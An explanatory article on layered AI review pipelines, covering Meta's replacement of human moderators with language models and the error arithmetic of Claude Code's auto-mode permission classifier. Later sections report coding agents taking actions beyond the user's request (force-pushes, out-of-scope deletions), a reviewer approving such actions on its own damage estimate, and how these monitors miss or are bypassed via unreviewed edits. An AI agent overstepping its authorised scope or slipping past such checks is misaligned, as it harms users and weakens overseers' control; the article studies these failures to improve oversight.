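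The number of wrongful removals can also fall because a platform removes fewer posts. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts a week, 160 of them wrongly, then becomes more cautious and removes 400, 40 of them wrongly. Wrongful removals fall by 75 per cent, but the share of removals that are wrong falls only from 16 to 10 per cent, and the platform now removes 360 real violations a week instead of 840.

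By May 2025 Meta was also using the models to remove items from the human reviewers' queue when the company was "highly confident" that the items broke no rule. Human reviewers, who previously would have dismissed those flags themselves, no longer see them. Meta made the change so that reviewers could spend their time on content more likely to be a violation. If a violating item is removed from the queue by mistake, it stays online, and no appeal will correct the error.

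In December 2025, Meta announced in its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) that it would move to newer models "over the next few years" and reduce human review where software could easily do the work. In March 2026, it released the full plan. Meta (2026) said it would rely less on outside vendors and use AI for repetitive reviews of graphic content and for areas such as drug sales and scams, where offenders keep changing their tactics. The vendors employ many of the people who had been doing this work. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names Accenture as one of the vendors.

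Meta promised to compare each model's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers, and to let the model enforce rules only once it had consistently outperformed the existing system. It also promised to keep the most complex and consequential decisions for people, such as appeals against disabled accounts and reports to law enforcement. Meta says in the announcement that people "play a key role" in these decisions, and on its transparency site that they make the final decision on account appeals. The second statement is a firmer commitment, since a reviewer who reads and approves a model's recommendation could also be said to play a key role.

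Neither version mentions the original decision to disable an account, or an appeal over a single removed post. If Meta wrongly disables an account, the user may therefore have to appeal before a person considers the case.

The change happened faster than "the next few years" suggested. On 25 June 2026 the Financial Times reported that language models had taken over about half of Meta's human review requests, and that the company planned to reduce human involvement further by the end of the year, by more than 90 per cent for some types of content. A Chinese summary, 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), attributes this to four people familiar with the matter. It dates the change to 2026, while The Decoder dates it to 2025, and adds that the plan covers advertisements as well as posts and could save Meta billions of dollars a year. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation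 instead of human reviewers* (2026) reports that the newspaper's sources believe Meta is mainly trying to help pay for its investments in AI, which Meta denies.

The 50 per cent is a share of the work that would otherwise have gone to people, not of all moderation, since software was already making many decisions without a reviewer. Later accounts are less clear about this. *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*, published by APC, an international network of digital-rights groups, reports that Meta planned to replace 90 per cent of its content moderation with AI, but omits that the figure applied only to certain types of content. The figures come from unnamed people, but they fit the direction Meta had announced three months earlier, so the broad picture is probably right.

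Contractors are likely to lose work first, because Meta can let their contracts expire. APC says that the 8,000 jobs Meta cut in May 2026 also included some on its own integrity teams, which deal with abuse and other harmful content.

According to heise online, Meta first used Google's Gemini in the pipeline and then told employees to switch to Muse Spark, a model from its own laboratory. The training material included human reviewers' past decisions on appeals. An operator has to repeat its tests after a switch like this, because an error rate measured with Gemini doesn't carry over to Muse Spark.

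### How a model learns the reviewer's job

A general-purpose language model doesn't apply a platform's rules well without further training, and good training examples are expensive. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, Liu, Lu and colleagues at Meta (2025) describe how the company produces them. Policy staff first label a few hundred examples, then spend a couple of months training expert reviewers, who produce a few hundred labels a week. Getting from a few hundred good labels to a few thousand usually takes several months and raises the cost of labelling at least tenfold.

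The researchers therefore tried reinforcement learning on three moderation tasks from Meta's products. In the example they give, the model receives the policy as a series of steps, along with the post, the account's name, profile text and stated country, its number of followers and some recent posts. It reasons in writing, then answers each step and gives an overall verdict. For every case, the model writes several such answers. Software scores each one and compares it with the rest of the group:

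A = (R − μ) / σ

R is the answer's reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Training makes answers with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. For example, if matching the expert's label earns 1 and missing it earns 0, and one answer out of four matches, that answer gets an A of about 1.73 and the other three get about −0.58 each. Models trained this way on a few hundred examples often matched or outperformed models trained conventionally on tens of thousands. People have to produce the labels, so needing fewer examples is attractive to a company that wants to employ fewer people.

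But rewarding only the correct verdict gives a lucky guess the same reward as a careful analysis. As training went on, the models' explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50, until some consisted of little more than "true" or "false". When the researchers trained a model conventionally first, its explanations stayed orderly but more often contained claims that had no basis in the policy, because the model had learned to write plausible reasons for the expected verdict. Liu and colleagues reduced these problems by also rewarding format, length and the quality of the reasoning, which another language model grades against a list of criteria. A platform that showed users explanations from a badly trained model could give them convincing reasons that had little to do with why their posts were removed.

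Written reasoning also makes a model's confidence harder to use. The model has usually stated its conclusion before it gives its verdict, so the probability it assigns to that verdict is close to 0 or 1 even when the conclusion is wrong. A threshold then can't separate doubtful cases from clear ones. One solution is to run the same case several times and average the results, so that a post judged a violation in seven runs out of ten scores about 0.7. This requires more computation, but a rule such as Meta's, which clears an item only when the company is highly confident, depends on a reliable confidence score.

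*Filter-And-Refine*, a paper by nine TikTok researchers, avoids the difficulty by having the model answer with a single word and no reasoning, which gives a graded score in one run. The paper doesn't name the platform used for its live test. The researchers call the first stage of their cascade a router and the second a ranker, and they trained the two in quite different ways.

The router looks for videos that resemble known high-risk examples, called seeds. It turns each video into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar videos. Staff choose some of the seeds by hand, and clustering software, which groups similar videos, helps find others. The router needs no labelled examples for training, and the operator can add seeds for a new kind of violation without retraining anything. However, a violation that looks like none of the seeds may never reach the ranker.

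The ranker combines Mistral-7B, an open language model with 7 billion parameters, and a component that converts images into numbers the model can use. Wang and colleagues trained it on 300,000 examples. One third were general questions about pictures, one third were video captions that point out possible violations, and one third were moderation cases with human labels, in the same proportions as the videos that the router passes on. Training on all three parts together took about 20 hours on eight graphics processors. A version trained in two steps was almost as accurate, and new moderation data requires repeating only the second step, which uses the moderation cases.

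This training accounts for nearly all of the improvement. Before it, the language model had an F1 score of 31 out of 100, below the 37 scored by an ordinary video classifier. Afterwards it scored 61. Wang and colleagues describe the rise from 37 to 61 as a 66.5 per cent improvement, which is correct as a relative increase but could easily be mistaken for a level of accuracy. If precision and the share of violations caught were equal, an F1 of 61 would mean that about four in ten marked videos were harmless and that the model missed about four in ten violations.

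That result comes from 50,000 videos that the router had already selected. These are harder to judge than ordinary uploads because the router had removed the obviously harmless ones, so the score probably understates how well the model would do on all traffic. But the test also excludes any violations that the router filtered out.

In the live test, automatic action increased by an average of 41 per cent, ranging from 22 per cent for one kind of violation to 66 per cent for another. Wang and colleagues don't say how many of these extra actions replaced moderators' decisions and how many applied to videos that nobody would have reviewed. They do report that the ranker needed only 2 per cent as many human-labelled examples as the older classifier.

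Their figures for computation are not quite consistent. The router passes 2.5 per cent of videos to the ranker, yet the whole cascade reportedly needs only 1.5 per cent of the computation that running the language model on every video would take. The ranker alone should need about 2.5 per cent, unless the videos it receives take unusually little computation to process. Either figure would still be a very large saving.

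### Meta's results and its employees' accounts

For Meta, the evidence on quality comes from the company's published figures, its summaries of internal tests and what employees have told reporters.

By Meta's estimates, the precision of its removals held steady on Facebook and rose on Instagram while language models were taking over about half of the review requests. In the third quarter of 2025, Meta estimated that more than 90 per cent of its removals on Facebook and more than 87 per cent on Instagram were correct. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives about 91 and 92 per cent for the end of June 2026. If the models had been removing acceptable posts at a much higher rate than people did, these averages should have fallen.

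Precision figures for removals, however, don't count posts that the platform leaves up but shows to hardly anyone. Averages over several months also smooth out short failures. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), a bug more than doubled the number of false positives for a very brief period in late 2025. Meta also says it wrongly removed fewer than one in 1,000 of all items posted in the third quarter of 2025, but at 200 billion items a quarter, that would still allow for almost 200 million wrongful removals.

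Precision also can't show how many violations remain online. For that, Meta publishes prevalence, an estimate of how often people's views of content are views of violating content. Most categories have stayed roughly level since the end of 2024. The clearest exception is violent and graphic content on Facebook:

| Quarter | Prevalence on Facebook | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
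| Q4 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Q1 2025 | about 0.09% | More such content shared, and work to reduce wrongful removals |
| Q3 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new reviewer training, which changed how samples were labelled |
| Q4 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to automated detection |
| Q2 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

The reported rate has tripled in a year and a half. Meta acknowledged in August 2025 that some of the increase came from reducing wrongful removals. Some also came from a change in labelling. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much of the rest reflects news events and how much reflects weaker enforcement.

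By contrast, the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11 per cent at the end of 2025 to 0.07–0.08 per cent in the second quarter of 2026. Meta attributes this to language models that closed gaps in enforcement. The fall is the most direct public evidence that the models help outside a test. But Meta announced in March 2026 that it was starting to use AI to measure prevalence as well, and that its next reports would reflect this. The two figures may therefore have been measured differently, and the same kind of software may have both removed nudity and estimated how much was left.

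In Meta's best-known test results, models make on average 13 per cent fewer mistakes than human reviewers and find 10 per cent more violations. Both figures are relative to how well the reviewers did. If reviewers found 800 of 1,000 violations, the models would find 880, and the miss rate would fall from 20 to 12 per cent. If reviewers found only 500, the models would find 550 and still miss 45 per cent.

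Other tests gave more dramatic results. In one, AI caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as Meta's review teams, with a mistake rate more than 60 per cent lower. In another, user reports about impersonators of the most frequently impersonated celebrities fell by more than 80 per cent. A separate system stopped 5,000 login-theft attempts a day that no review team had caught. These results mostly concern finding violations, which is the first stage's job. A system that can search far more content than people can will find more violations even if it is no better at judging a single post. However, the lower mistake rate for solicitation suggests that judgement improved there too. The celebrity result is less direct evidence, since reports can fall because there are fewer impersonators or because fewer people report them.

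Some employees, however, told the Financial Times in June 2026 that Meta was moving too fast, that the models blocked or hid harmless posts, and that the company didn't have adequate ways of measuring performance. Meta rejects all of these claims. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, recounts for the technology site Futurism what other employees told the Guardian in November. They said the models often misunderstand nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and take down posts that should stay up. They also said some teams have shrunk to two-thirds or half of their former size. One employee had repeatedly tried to contact certain teams about a problem and found that they no longer existed.

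Accounts like these are good evidence about things the speakers see for themselves, such as whether a team still exists or how hard it has become to correct a mistake, but poor evidence about rates. An employee who handles complaints sees the failures and not the millions of decisions that went well, and may also fear losing their job to the software. Meta's statistics, by contrast, cover a great many decisions but show little about any particular group of users.

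Automated review can reduce mistakes overall while increasing them in smaller languages. Suppose human reviewers make 1,000 mistakes, 800 in widely spoken languages and 200 in smaller ones, and the models that replace them make 600 and 270 respectively. The total falls by 13 per cent, to 870, but mistakes in the smaller languages rise by 35 per cent. This could happen even though Meta's new systems cover many languages, because coverage means only that a system will attempt decisions in a language.

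Staff cuts can also cancel out a gain in accuracy. If mistakes fall by 13 per cent but the team that corrects them loses half its members, each remaining member has about 74 per cent more mistakes to deal with. This would explain why, according to the employees Harrison Dupré quotes, it has become much harder to get a difficult case to someone who can help, even for a user who knows somebody at Meta. The company replied that people can appeal decisions they think are wrong.

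Results broken down by language and region would do more to settle the disagreement than further averages. Aswad and the Oversight Board's other co-chairs had asked for something similar in March, urging Meta to publish its test results, show how the models perform "across different cultures and conflict zones", and regularly audit their performance in actual use. When Meta answered the Guardian in November, it cited its "latest tests" and gave the same two averages the press had reported in June.

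## How errors combine across the two stages

Meta's averages compare language models with human reviewers, but users are affected by the output of the whole pipeline, which combines the mistakes of both stages. Under confirmatory review, where both stages must agree, two multiplications give the pipeline's error rates.

### Multiplying the rates

In the earlier example, the detector flagged 180 of the 200 violations, so its recall, the share of violations it catches, was 90 per cent. The reviewer confirmed 162 of those 180, which is also 90 per cent, and 0.9 × 0.9 gives 81 per cent for the pipeline. In general, if r₁ is the first stage's recall and r₂ is the share of flagged violations that the second stage confirms, the pipeline's recall is:

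R = r₁ × r₂

The same holds for false positives. If the first stage flags a share f₁ of harmless items, and the second stage confirms a share f₂ of those mistaken flags, the pipeline's false positive rate is:

F = f₁ × f₂

Neither r₂ nor f₂ can exceed 1, so adding a second stage can never raise either product. The loss of recall is easier to see in terms of miss rates, where m₁ = 1 − r₁ and m₂ = 1 − r₂:

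M = m₁ + (1 − m₁) × m₂

The first term covers violations that the detector never flagged, so the second stage cannot change it. The second term covers violations that the detector flagged and the reviewer then dismissed, and at best it is zero. With the example's numbers, M is 10 per cent plus 9 per cent, or 19 per cent. Doctors face the same problem when they order tests in sequence. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) point out in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests performed in sequence* that a false negative on the first test keeps the patient from getting the second, however good the second may be.

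Engineers were multiplying pass rates across stages long before language models. The face detector in *Robust Real-Time Face Detection* (Viola and Jones, 2004) runs each patch of an image through as many as 38 classifiers and discards the patch as soon as one rejects it. Suppose ten such classifiers each keep 99 per cent of faces and 30 per cent of everything else. Together they keep about 90 per cent of faces (0.99¹⁰) and only about six in a million of the other patches (0.3¹⁰). Filters that each let through many false positives can together let through very few and still find most faces, provided that each filter misses almost none. Viola and Jones set their first classifier, which checks only two features of the image, to pass every face in their validation set along with half of everything else. *Time for a diagnostic sea-change*, an article on testing for tropical diseases, describes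 the same order in HIV testing, where a highly sensitive test comes first and a highly specific one confirms its positive results.

Ordinary training doesn't produce a first stage of this kind, because it gives missed faces and false alarms equal weight. In *Fast and Robust Classification using Asymmetric AdaBoost and a Detector Cascade*, the same two researchers gave missed faces more weight during training. At a detection rate of 91 per cent, the resulting detector made about half as many false alarms as one trained the usual way.

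An operator has to measure r₂ and f₂ on flagged items, not on ordinary traffic. The first stage has already discarded the easy cases, so later stages get harder ones and tend to make more false alarms. A reviewer might wrongly mark 1 per cent of all harmless posts but 10 per cent of the harmless posts that a detector has flagged. If the operator in the example multiplied the detector's 5 per cent by 1 per cent, it would expect about five wrongful removals among the 9,800 harmless posts, but it would get 49.

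Often only the standalone rates for each stage are available. Makers of medical tests usually publish only these, according to Böttcher and Felder (2025) in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*. Standalone rates still limit what the combined result can be. When both tests must be positive, the combined recall is at least the sum of the two recalls minus 1, a bound given in *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias*, and at most the lower of the two. Two stages that each catch 90 per cent of violations alone will therefore catch between 80 and 90 per cent together. Multiplying the two recalls gives 81 per cent, but that is right only if the stages make their mistakes independently, which two language models may well not do.

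### Auto mode, stage by stage

Few companies publish error rates for each stage. Anthropic did for Claude Code's auto mode, in which a quick yes-or-no check flags risky commands and a second call to the same model reasons about the flagged ones. The last column of the table applies the two products to Anthropic's figures.

| Test set | Measure | First stage | Both stages | Flags the second stage dismisses |
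|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions | False positive rate | 8.5% | 0.4% | 95% of false flags |
| 52 real actions that went beyond the user's request | Miss rate | 6.6% | 17% | 11% of true flags |
| 1,000 synthetic data leaks | Miss rate | 1.8% | 5.7% | 4% of true flags |

For harmless actions, f₂ is 0.4 divided by 8.5, or 4.7 per cent, so the second stage dismisses about 95 per cent of false flags. For the 52 real actions, the first stage flags 93.4 per cent and the pipeline blocks 83 per cent, so r₂ is about 89 per cent and the second stage dismisses about 11 per cent of true flags. The second stage dismisses false flags almost nine times as readily as true ones, so it is clearly not dismissing flags at random. But it also raises the miss rate on real actions from 6.6 per cent to 17 per cent, about two and a half times the first-stage rate.

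With only 52 cases, chance could have shifted these rates considerably. The 17 per cent miss rate represents nine actions and has a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 9 to 30 per cent. The 11 per cent figure is even less certain because it rests on five or six dismissed flags out of 48 or 49, which gives a range of about 5 to 24 per cent. The first-stage figure of 6.6 per cent can't be a simple count, since three misses out of 52 would be 5.8 per cent and four would be 7.7 per cent. Anthropic doesn't explain the figure, though averaging several runs could produce it.

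The synthetic set is large enough to narrow the range for its 5.7 per cent to 4.4–7.3 per cent. But it consists of generated attempts to send data out, many of them disguised, and the classifier evidently catches those more easily than an agent's ordinary overreach. Anthropic calls the 17 per cent "the honest number", but the set behind it isn't a random sample of dangerous actions. Anthropic collected it from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards, so it omits overreach that nobody noticed.

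When Anthropic examined dangerous actions that the pipeline had let through, it found that in most cases the classifier had identified the danger but accepted weak evidence that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might ask Claude to clean up a pull request, which is a proposed set of changes to a project. Claude then tries to force-push, which would overwrite the history on the server, and the classifier treats the request as permission. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. The problem is probably hard to fix because the second stage clears most false alarms the same way, by finding that the user did ask for the action.

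### One million actions

To illustrate these rates, suppose Claude Code sends a million actions to the classifier and 1,000 of them are dangerous. This base rate of 0.1 per cent is an assumption, since Anthropic hasn't published one. The table uses the miss rates for real actions.

| | Dangerous actions stopped | Dangerous actions let through | Harmless actions stopped | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
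| First stage alone | 934 | 66 | 84,915 | 1.1% |
| Both stages | 830 | 170 | 3,996 | 17% |

The first stage flags 85,849 actions, and about 99 per cent of those flags are false. If each flag blocked a command, the agent would be nearly unusable. The second stage cuts the wrongful blocks to 3,996 and raises precision to 17 per cent, but it also releases 104 dangerous actions that the first stage had flagged. These make up more than 60 per cent of the pipeline's 170 misses, so improving the second stage would reduce misses more than improving the first. The second stage can't catch the other 66, because the first stage never flagged them.

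Adding the second stage makes blocks more reliable but permissions less reliable. About one in 13,900 permitted actions is dangerous with the first stage alone, compared with about one in 5,900 with both stages. Fanshawe and colleagues describe the same tendency in medicine, where requiring two positive tests usually makes a positive diagnosis more reliable and a negative one less reliable.

Of the 81,023 flags that the second stage dismisses, 104 are for dangerous actions, or one in 779. That is only slightly above the rate of one in 1,000 among all actions, so an action whose flag is dismissed is about as likely to be dangerous as it was before any screening. Actions that the first stage never flagged are much safer, at one in 13,900. Even so, a reviewer who rechecked the dismissed flags to find the dangerous actions among them would have to go through hundreds of harmless ones for each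 dangerous one.

Precision depends heavily on the assumed base rate and is easiest to calculate with odds. A block multiplies the odds that an action is dangerous by R/F, which here is 83 divided by 0.4, or about 208. The first stage contributes a factor of 11 and the second a factor of 19. Before screening, the odds are 1 to 999, so after a block they are 208 to 999, a probability of 17 per cent.

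| Dangerous actions per million (assumed) | Precision, first stage alone | Precision, both stages | Dangerous actions flagged and then released |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | 2% | about 10 |
| 1,000 | 1.1% | 17% | 104 |
| 10,000 | 10% | 68% | about 1,040 |

A careful agent would therefore make its permission system look worse. If a new model attempted a tenth as many dangerous actions, the pipeline would release only about ten per million actions instead of 104, but 98 per cent of its blocks would stop safe actions. An operator that judged the system by precision alone might then loosen it, even though precision fell because dangerous actions became rarer.

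### The same classifier on harder work

The million-action example also uses fixed error rates, although real rates vary with the kind of work. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 requests to run servers and manage software, written so that the user's aim was clear but the permitted targets were not. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode missed 81 per cent of those that exceeded the permitted scope.

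Part of the reason lies outside the classifier. Edits inside the project folder, which auto mode doesn't review, were 36.8 per cent of the agent's actions. Sometimes the expected command wasn't available, so the agent got the same effect by editing a file. An unreviewed route of this sort adds a third factor to the product:

R = (share of dangerous actions that reach the classifier) × r₁ × r₂

The classifier missed 70.3 per cent of the dangerous actions among the 160 actions that reached it, so r₁ × r₂ was 29.7 per cent. Recall for the whole system was 19 per cent, which means about 64 per cent of the dangerous actions reached the classifier (19 ÷ 29.7). Two perfect stages would therefore still have missed more than a third. The classifier also blocked 31.9 per cent of the harmless actions it reviewed, compared with 0.4 per cent in Anthropic's own traffic. Ji and colleagues attribute the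 gap to the different workload and don't regard their result as contradicting Anthropic's.

A newer version did little better on the same 128 tasks in November. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, found that Claude Code's classifier blocked 11 of 24 out-of-scope actions (46 per cent) and 19 of 52 permitted ones (37 per cent). R/F was therefore about 1.3 instead of 208, so a block on these tasks was hardly any evidence that an action was out of scope. Codex blocked smaller shares of both, 6 of 84 out-of-scope actions and 12 of 116 permitted ones. So did Qwen Code, a coding agent from the Chinese company Alibaba, which blocked 7 of 35 and 15 of 49.

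Of the 143 out-of-scope actions across the three products, 132 broke a rule that nobody had told the checker. For example, a user might ask the agent to delete old files from certain experiments without saying that colleagues' files were off limits. When the researchers added the missing rule to each request and submitted the same actions again, Claude Code's miss rate fell from 67 to 8 per cent and its false positive rate fell from 42 to 2 per cent. Moving a threshold could not have lowered both rates, because it reduces one kind of error by increasing the other. However, the added rules were complete and correct because the researchers took them from the benchmark's answer key, and real users would write worse ones.

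These samples are small, and the classifier's results can vary between runs on the same actions. It missed 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 actions in three rounds of testing.

One experiment accidentally removed the second stage. When Yang and colleagues replaced Claude Code's checking model with a stronger one, Claude Opus 5.5, the new model refused to answer any of the 197 requests that reached the reasoning stage. Claude Code blocks an action if its checker returns no verdict, so every first-stage flag became a block. Misses fell from 10 of 24 to one. On a separate set of 224 permitted actions, wrongful blocks rose from 23 to 134, which was 60 per cent of the set. An operator's rule for missing verdicts can therefore matter more than its choice of model. If the default had been to run an action unless the second stage confirmed the flag, the same failure would have let every action through.

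### When either stage is enough

An operator could also act whenever at least one of the two stages finds a violation. In medicine this rule goes by the name "believe the positive", and confirmatory review corresponds to "believe the negative". Under the either-suffices rule, the pipeline misses a violation only if both stages miss it, and leaves a harmless item alone only if both stages clear it:

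R = 1 − (1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂)

F = 1 − (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂)

Here r₂ and f₂ are the second stage's rates on items that the first stage did *not* flag. If the reviewer in the 10,000-post example had the same rates on those as on the flagged posts, the two rules would compare as follows:

| | Violations caught | Harmless posts marked | Posts the second stage reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both must agree | 162 of 200 | 49 | 670 |
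| Either suffices | 198 of 200 | 1,421 | 9,330 |

The either-suffices rule catches nearly everything and marks about 29 times as many harmless posts. The real difference would probably be smaller, since unflagged posts are mostly easy to judge, but the last column would stay the same. The design is rare at large volumes because the reviewer has to examine every post the detector didn't flag, which is almost all of them, so the operator loses the saving that justified two stages. A reviewer that sees only flagged posts can't change the outcome under this rule, because the detector's flag has already triggered the action.

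Economists have studied the same choice in organisations. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz compare hierarchies, in which a project needs approval at each level, with "polyarchies", in which several people can each start a project without the others' agreement. Hierarchies reject more good projects but accept fewer bad ones. Auto mode is a hierarchy for blocking a command, since both stages must agree to block it, and a polyarchy for running one, since either stage can allow it. A dangerous command therefore has two chances to pass, so the miss rates of the two stages accumulate.

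Anthropic's safeguard against weapons help falls between the two rules because it averages the scores of the probe and the second classifier. Each extra point from the probe lowers the classifier score needed for a refusal by about 1.2 points. On stored jailbreak attempts, Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe and the classifier together stopped more attacks than either alone, and that roughly equal weights worked best. But averaging doesn't help with an exchange that the probe never escalates, so the first term of the miss formula remains.

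### Which mistake costs more

In the million-action example, the second stage prevents 80,919 wrongful blocks and causes 104 misses. If the cost of running it is negligible, it is worthwhile as long as those misses cost less than those blocks:

cost of one miss / cost of one wrongful block < 80,919 / 104 ≈ 778

Letting the second stage dismiss flags is better than using the first stage alone if a miss is less than 778 times as bad as a wrongful block. This break-even number is the count of harmless actions for each dangerous one among the dismissed flags. It is uncertain because it relies on 52 cases. It would be about 1,700 if the second stage dismisses 5 per cent of true flags, and about 360 if it dismisses 24 per cent. It also depends on the base rate, and falls to about 77 when one action in 100 is dangerous.

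Dismissing flags is safe on, say, a cooking forum where a detector flags rude comments. If the second stage wrongly dismisses a flag, the comment stays up until a member reports it and a moderator deletes it. A wrongful deletion annoys someone who did nothing wrong. Rude comments are more common than dangerous commands, so suppose they make up 2 per cent of all comments. With auto mode's error rates, the break-even number would then be 38. Hardly anyone would consider one rude comment as bad as 38 wrongful deletions, so the forum should use the second stage.

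If a command could erase a company's only copy of its customer records, the first flag should stop the coding agent until a person has reviewed the command, even though almost all such flags are false. A wrongful block usually means one more attempt, which takes perhaps ten seconds, so 778 wrongful blocks would add a little over two hours. Losing the records would do far more harm than that delay.

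Ten seconds understates the burden, though, if the operator applies the strict rule to everything. With the first stage alone, a session would reach Claude Code's limit of twenty blocks after about 235 harmless actions, compared with 5,000 for the full pipeline. The user would then have to approve commands by hand again. Many users would probably switch the checks off instead, which would make the miss rate 100 per cent. A strict rule is more likely to stay in use if it covers only irreversible commands.

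Böttcher and Felder analyse the same trade-off for a longer sequence of up to three bowel cancer tests, with treatment only if every test used is positive. A stool test for blood finds 73 per cent of cancers. Adding a DNA test as confirmation lowers that to 68 per cent, and adding a colonoscopy as well lowers it to 61 per cent. The share of healthy people who test positive falls from 3.6 per cent to 0.4 per cent and then to below 0.1 per cent. For a group in which 2 per cent have cancer, the best number of confirmations falls as the benefit of treating a sick person grows relative to the harm of treating a healthy one. All three tests are worthwhile if the benefit is less than about 2.3 times the harm, two are better between 2.3 and 20 times, and the stool test alone is best above 20 times. The calculation includes the cost of the tests and assumes that they err independently.

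Software can also weigh the consequences separately for each action. Codex's reviewer rates how well the user has authorised an action and how risky the action is. In one of Yang and colleagues' runs with explicitly stated rules, the reviewer gave 76 of 84 out-of-scope actions a low rating for authorisation. Of those 76, it blocked all 46 that it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk. In 15 of the 16 approvals, its written reasons mentioned that the action was reversible, limited in scope or small. This may be a sensible way to avoid needless interruptions, but it replaces the user's limit with the model's estimate of the damage. An operator that wants some limits to hold regardless of that estimate has to write this into the approval rule.

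## When the second stage repeats or inherits the first stage's mistakes

Multiplying two error rates gives the right answer only if the stages make their mistakes independently. Suppose two reviewers each wrongly mark 5 per cent of harmless posts. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will mark the same harmless post 0.25 per cent of the time (0.05 × 0.05). If the same posts tend to confuse both of them, the figure is higher:

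P(both wrong) = e₁ × e₂ + ρ × √(e₁(1 − e₁) × e₂(1 − e₂))

e₁ and e₂ are the reviewers' error rates on all harmless posts, and ρ is the correlation between their mistakes, which is 0 if the mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. With a correlation of 0.5, both reviewers mark the same 2.6 per cent or so of harmless posts, roughly ten times as many as if their mistakes were unrelated. The table applies the formula to the 9,800 harmless posts in the earlier example.

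| Correlation | Harmless posts both reviewers mark | Number out of 9,800 | Share of the first reviewer's false flags that the second confirms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 25 | 5% |
| 0.2 | 1.2% | 118 | 24% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 257 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 5% | 490 | 100% |

Even a modest correlation between the two stages' mistakes can greatly increase wrongful removals. In the previous section's example, a correlation of about 0.2 raised the expected number from five to 49.

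Under confirmatory review, by contrast, correlation reduces missed violations. Two stages that each catch 90 per cent of violations would together catch 81 per cent if their errors were independent, but 85.5 per cent with a correlation of 0.5, because the reviewer dismisses fewer of the violations that the detector caught. At a correlation of 1, the reviewer dismisses none of those violations, but it also corrects no false alarms.

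### Evidence that separate reviewers err together

In the 1980s some engineers hoped to make safety-critical software more reliable by having several people write the same program separately and taking a vote among the outputs. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson ran every program on a million random test cases. Six programs never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1 per cent of the tests. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same test about 126 times, but this happened 1,255 times. On two tests, eight programs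 failed together.

The students had instructions not to discuss the project, and the shared faults appeared at both universities. Four programmers, for example, compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give the wrong result when the computer rounds the numbers. Knight and Leveson didn't blame the specification, which they had already corrected after an earlier experiment. One explanation they offer is that some parts of a problem are harder, so different people get them wrong in the same way.

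*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern across more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. These percentages can't be used directly in the formula above. A reviewer deciding whether a post breaks a rule has only two possible answers, so two reviewers that are both wrong always agree. A pipeline's operator needs to know how often both reviewers are wrong about the same post.

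Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built their measure on one that comes closer to this:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

"Agreement" here means that both models are right or both are wrong. Two models that are each right 90 per cent of the time would agree on 82 per cent of questions by chance. If they agree on 91 per cent, their similarity is 0.5. For yes-or-no decisions by equally accurate reviewers, this similarity equals ρ. Goel and colleagues' version also accounts for which wrong answer each model prefers and how strongly. Across 130 models, similarity rose with accuracy, even between models from different developers. If an operator upgrades both stages, each may therefore make fewer mistakes, but the two may have a larger share of their mistakes in common.

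Similarity also affects how one model judges another's work, which matters when the second stage reviews a chatbot or a coding agent. In Goel and colleagues' tests, a large Qwen model judged 71 per cent of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct, and 67 per cent of a Llama model's. But the Llama model scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions, with 51 per cent against the smaller Qwen model's 41. All nine judges tested favoured models similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

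For a direct estimate of ρ, Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven companies 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39. A formula from survey sampling converts this into a number of independent votes, where k is the number of judges:

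n = k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

Nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones, and by the same formula two would be equivalent to 1.4. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9.1 per cent of the time, whereas independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02 per cent of the time. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46. People had disagreed strongly about a third of the sentence pairs, which might explain some of this, but even on 179 easy pairs the panel was equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges.

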